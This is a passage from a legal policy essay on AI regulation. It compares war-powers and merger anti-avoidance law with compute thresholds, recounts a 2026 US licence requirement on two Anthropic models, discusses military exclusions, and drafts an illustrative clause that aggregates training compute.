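*Smith v. Obama* avoided that problem because the plaintiff was an army captain serving in the campaign against the Islamic State, which he argued Congress had never authorised. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that he lacked standing too, and that the case raised a "political question", which the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. An appeals court vacated the ruling in 2018, after the case had become moot, so it doesn't bind later courts, but nobody has obtained the opposite ruling.

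In *Dellums v. Bush* (1990), a judge thought a court could forbid an unauthorised war at the request of members of Congress, but he refused to stop President George H. W. Bush from attacking Iraq because the case had come too early. However, an appeals court held in 1971 that Congress had approved the Vietnam War by paying for it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress Declines to Demand a Say in the Iran War* warns that courts may also treat inaction by Congress as consent, which would reverse the meaning that the table gives to Congress's silence.

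The Iran war might give a court an easier case. At a discussion summarised in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution*, Tess Bridgeman argued that a judge would not need to define "hostilities", since the administration had conceded that they began on 28 February. Brian Finucane suggested that the owner of a ship seized in the blockade might bring a case like those of the 1860s, though he said the government had so far avoided creating such a case.

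A commercial regulator has none of these difficulties. The statute gives it the right to sue, and a court can order the company to produce its records. The regulator is also independent of the company. The Justice Department could sue Canon over a disguised purchase, but it defends the president in a war-powers case. Courts can hear military disputes, as in Germany, where the constitution lets parliamentary groups bring disputes with the government to the Constitutional Court. The case about the AWACS flights began this way.

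### Whether a developer needs the same freedom

The framers of the US Constitution had reasons for leaving the president some freedom in war. As Ruhl recounts, James Madison persuaded them to give Congress the power to "declare" war rather than "make" it, so that the president could repel a sudden attack. James Iredell argued that military command needed "secrecy, dispatch, and decision", which only one person could provide. Pierce Butler wanted the president to have the power to start a war, since he thought a president would not do so without the nation's support, but no other delegate supported giving the president that power. Later defenders of presidential power have added that the president alone speaks for the country abroad.

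Urgency is a poor reason to exempt a developer that is training a model, because a large run takes weeks or months and the developer knows its approximate size in advance. Urgency matters more if a company has to release a model quickly to stop a cyberattack. A law could let the company act first and report within days, much as German law does for urgent military deployments.

Developers have some reason for secrecy, because a public safety report could expose an unrepaired flaw or a trade secret. But they can still give the regulator that information in confidence. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lets a developer redact its public reports if it sends the government the full version.

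The other reasons do not apply to a private developer. It has no constitutional role in foreign affairs, and an accident may harm people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. A developer therefore has no good claim to be the final judge of whether it has passed a threshold.

Under current AI laws, the developer is the first to judge whether it meets a threshold, and often the only one with the figures. Merger notification is similar in that the buyer does the calculation. But a large merger is hard to hide from competitors and the press, whereas outsiders can often only guess how much computation went into a model. The federal bill would not help much, because its list of what a developer must publish about a new model doesn't include training compute. Its yearly audit begins only after a developer qualifies as large, so a company that undercounts its compute or spending might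 never be audited.

The penalties could still be substantial. The bill would allow up to $1 million for each violation of its transparency and reporting duties and count each day as a separate violation, so failing to file a required report for 30 days could cost up to $30 million. The US attorney general could sue, and so could state attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports. This enforcement would be much closer to that of merger law than to that of the War Powers Resolution.

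### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

For 18 days in June 2026, the United States required a licence for foreigners to use two AI models. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to show powerful models to the government before release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* reports that officials were to design a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models crossed its threshold. Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* notes that the scheme did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

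Anthropic released its Fable 5 model the following week. Three days later, on 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, a related model. The rule applied worldwide and covered foreign employees at Anthropic's American offices. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

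The government and the company gave different accounts of the reason. The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the demonstration the company had seen found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find too. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cited an unnamed official who blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said that other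 departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

The letter did not state how capable a model had to be before it needed a licence. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what standards and evidence the department had used, and whether other available models had the same ability. One of the four, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act a month later.

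On 26 June a second letter exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A customer with employees in Canada had sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so no court ruled on whether the first letter was lawful.

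There were good reasons to doubt that the export rules supported Commerce's licence requirement. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the requirement to people of every foreign nationality. It also treated access to a model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a user receives only answers, never the weights or source code, and that the Bureau had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The government could reply that distillation lets a determined user extract much of a model's ability from its answers. But engineers can also reconstruct a finished program's source code, and the export rules do not treat giving someone the program inside the United States as an export of the code.

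A government that acts by private letter is hard to evade by structuring, because nobody can train a model to just below an unpublished threshold. Officials can also respond to a danger that no statute foresaw. But a developer that wants to obey cannot tell what is forbidden, and a company with an equally capable model may receive no letter. The voluntary scheme is also less voluntary than it looks, since Kessler told the committee that the Bureau had "tools at our disposal" if companies did not follow it.

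American regulations already contain a published but unenforced licensing threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 requires a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Harvard essay describes the rule as rescinded, but the National Law Review found in July 2026 that Commerce had only announced that it would not enforce the rule, and that the text was still on the books. The threshold applies to weights, so it would not clearly have covered Fable's users, but developers can at least see in advance when they would need a licence. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it uses a transparent statutory process.

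### Military and national-security exclusions

Most rules for private developers don't cover work for the state. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion applies whatever type of entity does the work, so a defence contractor gets the same exclusion as the ministry that hired it.

If a defence ministry pays a company to build a target-recognition system on a commercial language model, the Act does not cover the finished system. The model's provider keeps its ordinary duties, however, because it also sells the model to civilians. If the contractor later sells the system to a police force, the Act applies to that use because law enforcement is not an excluded purpose under Recital 24.

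A model that a company trains only for the ministry is a harder case. The exclusion for military use mentions AI "systems", while nearby exclusions for research mention "systems or models". On a strict reading, the company could still owe the duties for a general-purpose model if supplying the ministry counts as placing the model on the market. But the Act leaves national security to the member states, and a government would probably rely on that to keep the Commission from intervening.

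The FRONTIER Act has no general exemption for defence contractors, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". If a contractor's work for the Pentagon counts as the government's activity, the contractor could leave the risks of that work out of its assessments. The War Powers Resolution does not count contractors, so an operation they ran with a powerful model could escape both laws. The word "lawful" offers some protection, but someone would have to decide whether the operation was lawful, and courts have usually declined to do so.

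The bill handles secret deployments better. A developer that supplies a model in confidence for national-security reasons may delay its public report, as long as it sends the report to the Commerce Department by the time of deployment. This keeps the deployment secret while letting someone other than the developer judge the model. A drafter could apply the same method to contractors in general by having them report to an official with security clearance.

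### The argument for an anti-avoidance clause

The case for such a clause in AI law has four premises:

1. The duties exist because of what a finished model can do, however many companies helped to train it.
2. Dividing the work can keep every participant below the threshold without making the finished model less capable.
3. Some developers will divide their work for that reason if the duties are costly enough.
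4. Legislators cannot list every possible division in advance.

If all four are true, a statute needs a general rule that disregards how the work was divided. Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, similarly argues that the EU's compute threshold encourages providers to keep their models below it without necessarily making them safer.

Dividing training work does not always preserve capability. Two models trained with 6 × 10^25 operations each are usually weaker than one trained with 1.2 × 10^26, and Rahman's simulations suggest that hiding a training run by spreading it across small sites also produces a worse model. Capability is much more likely to be preserved when one company continues training another's model, because the later work builds on the earlier.

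Developers may also not behave as predicted. The documented clustering just below a threshold is among mergers, where the parties can lose the deal by notifying regulators. A developer spending $70 million on computing has little reason to redesign a model to avoid publishing a report. It would have a much stronger incentive if AI laws required consent before training or release, so the need for a clause depends partly on what else the statute requires.

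A vague anti-evasion clause could also deter honest companies. Developers train smaller models to save money, and a regulator worried about large models should welcome this. If officials could treat every model at 90 per cent of the threshold as a suspected evasion, careful companies would stay further below it than the law requires, or leave the market. Intent to evade is difficult to prove too, because lawyers will soon advise companies not to record their reasons.

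The alternative to a general clause is a lower threshold, which would be simpler but would put duties on every small developer in order to reach the few that divide their work. That would not be worthwhile if avoidance is rare.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration and comes from no statute. It assumes a threshold of 10^26 operations.

> 1. A model's training compute includes all computation used to train it and every earlier model whose weights it builds on, whoever performed that computation.
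> 2. A person is responsible for computation performed by that person, an affiliate, a contractor following the person's specifications, or a partner in a joint training project.
> 3. A person who trains a model above the threshold, or has one trained, is its developer if responsible for at least 10^25 operations of its training compute.
> 4. If a main purpose of an arrangement is to avoid a duty under this Act, the authority may apply the Act as though the parties had not made the arrangement. Building a less capable model is not such an arrangement.
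> 5. A person who honestly disclosed an arrangement to the authority owes no penalty for the time before a decision under paragraph 4.

Paragraph 1 is an aggregation rule and paragraph 2 is an attribution rule. Neither depends on motive, and the authority would have to prove purpose only under paragraph 4, to the civil standard used in American merger law. The federal bill already has a rule like paragraph 2 for the licensed organisations that review the largest developers. They may subcontract part of a review but remain fully responsible for it. The bill has no equivalent rule for developers that subcontract their training.

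If a company has three subsidiaries each perform 4 × 10^25 operations on one model, the parent is responsible for the total of 1.2 × 10^26, and the authority can apply the clause without inquiring into motive. The clause is less effective if the company trains two separate models with 6 × 10^25 operations each and combines them in one product. Paragraph 1 doesn't add the two together because neither model builds on the other's weights. The authority would have to show under paragraph 4 that the company had split a planned larger model to avoid the law, and that the product was not simply less capable.

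If a retailer specifies a model and pays a laboratory to train it with 2 × 10^26 operations, both are developers, and the retailer's revenue counts towards any revenue test. A customer that buys a finished model is not responsible for its training. The difficult cases are in between, such as a client that asks only for a model that is good at answering customers in Spanish. A regulator would need to explain how detailed a specification must be to make the client a developer.

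If a subsidiary in Singapore trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and its American parent adds 3 × 10^25 at home, the parent is responsible for the full 1.1 × 10^26. If the subsidiary does all the work and nobody offers the model in the regulator's territory, the clause may not apply, because a rule for counting computation does not extend a law's jurisdiction. The evidence would also be abroad. The federal bill would require large developers to name their main owners, but not their subsidiaries.

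Suppose a consortium of twenty universities trains a shared research model, with each contributing 6 × 10^24 operations. The total is again 1.2 × 10^26, and because the universities are partners, each is responsible for all of it. Testing the model may well be justified, but twenty sets of reports would be excessive. The clause needs another sentence allowing the partners to choose one member to perform the duties, with the others liable only if that member fails to do so.

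**An independent fine-tuner.** A student spends 10^22 operations adapting a model that took 2 × 10^26 to train. This is a thousandth of the minimum in paragraph 3, so the clause places no duty on the student. A firm that adds 3 × 10^25 operations to another's 8 × 10^25 does become a developer, which settles the doubt about such firms under SB 53. But if three unrelated firms each add 9 × 10^24 operations to the 8 × 10^25 model, the total reaches 1.07 × 10^26 and nobody is responsible, because each added less than the minimum. The clause also doesn't cover distillation, since a distilled model does not inherit its teacher's weights.

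### Designating models below the threshold

A power to designate individual models would cover some of these remaining cases. To designate a model below the EU threshold, the Commission has to judge that its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold, but it doesn't have to prove that anyone divided the work or wanted to avoid the law. It could designate the model that the three fine-tuners produced. It could also designate a small model that had become dangerous through better algorithms, which no anti-avoidance clause would cover.

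The weakness of designation is that nobody has to notify the authority, as with small American mergers. The EU is somewhat better placed because providers of general-purpose models must document their training compute and show the record to the Commission's AI Office on request. However, providers of many free, open-source models are exempt from that duty, and other companies can build on these models most easily.

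A clause applies from the start, so a developer that ignores it risks a penalty for the whole period of noncompliance. Designation creates duties only once the Commission acts, which may be months after people have downloaded the model. Designation also poorly suits a product made of several models.

An earlier draft of California's SB 1047 was meant to get similar results without waiting for a regulator to act. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it would have covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Developers would have had to make that comparison themselves, using common benchmarks. Legislators dropped the test from the final bill. The Commission's power has the regulator make the judgement instead, which is easier for small developers but requires the regulator to have more staff and expertise.

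The June letter shows how designation can work without published criteria. But the Commission has to apply the criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, and a provider can ask for reassessment after six months or go to court. Those limits slow designation, and in an emergency a regulator might need to act before it has finished writing its reasons. A statute could allow that for a short fixed period, as the FRONTIER Act does with its 45-day provisional orders, and require the regulator to publish findings before extending the action.
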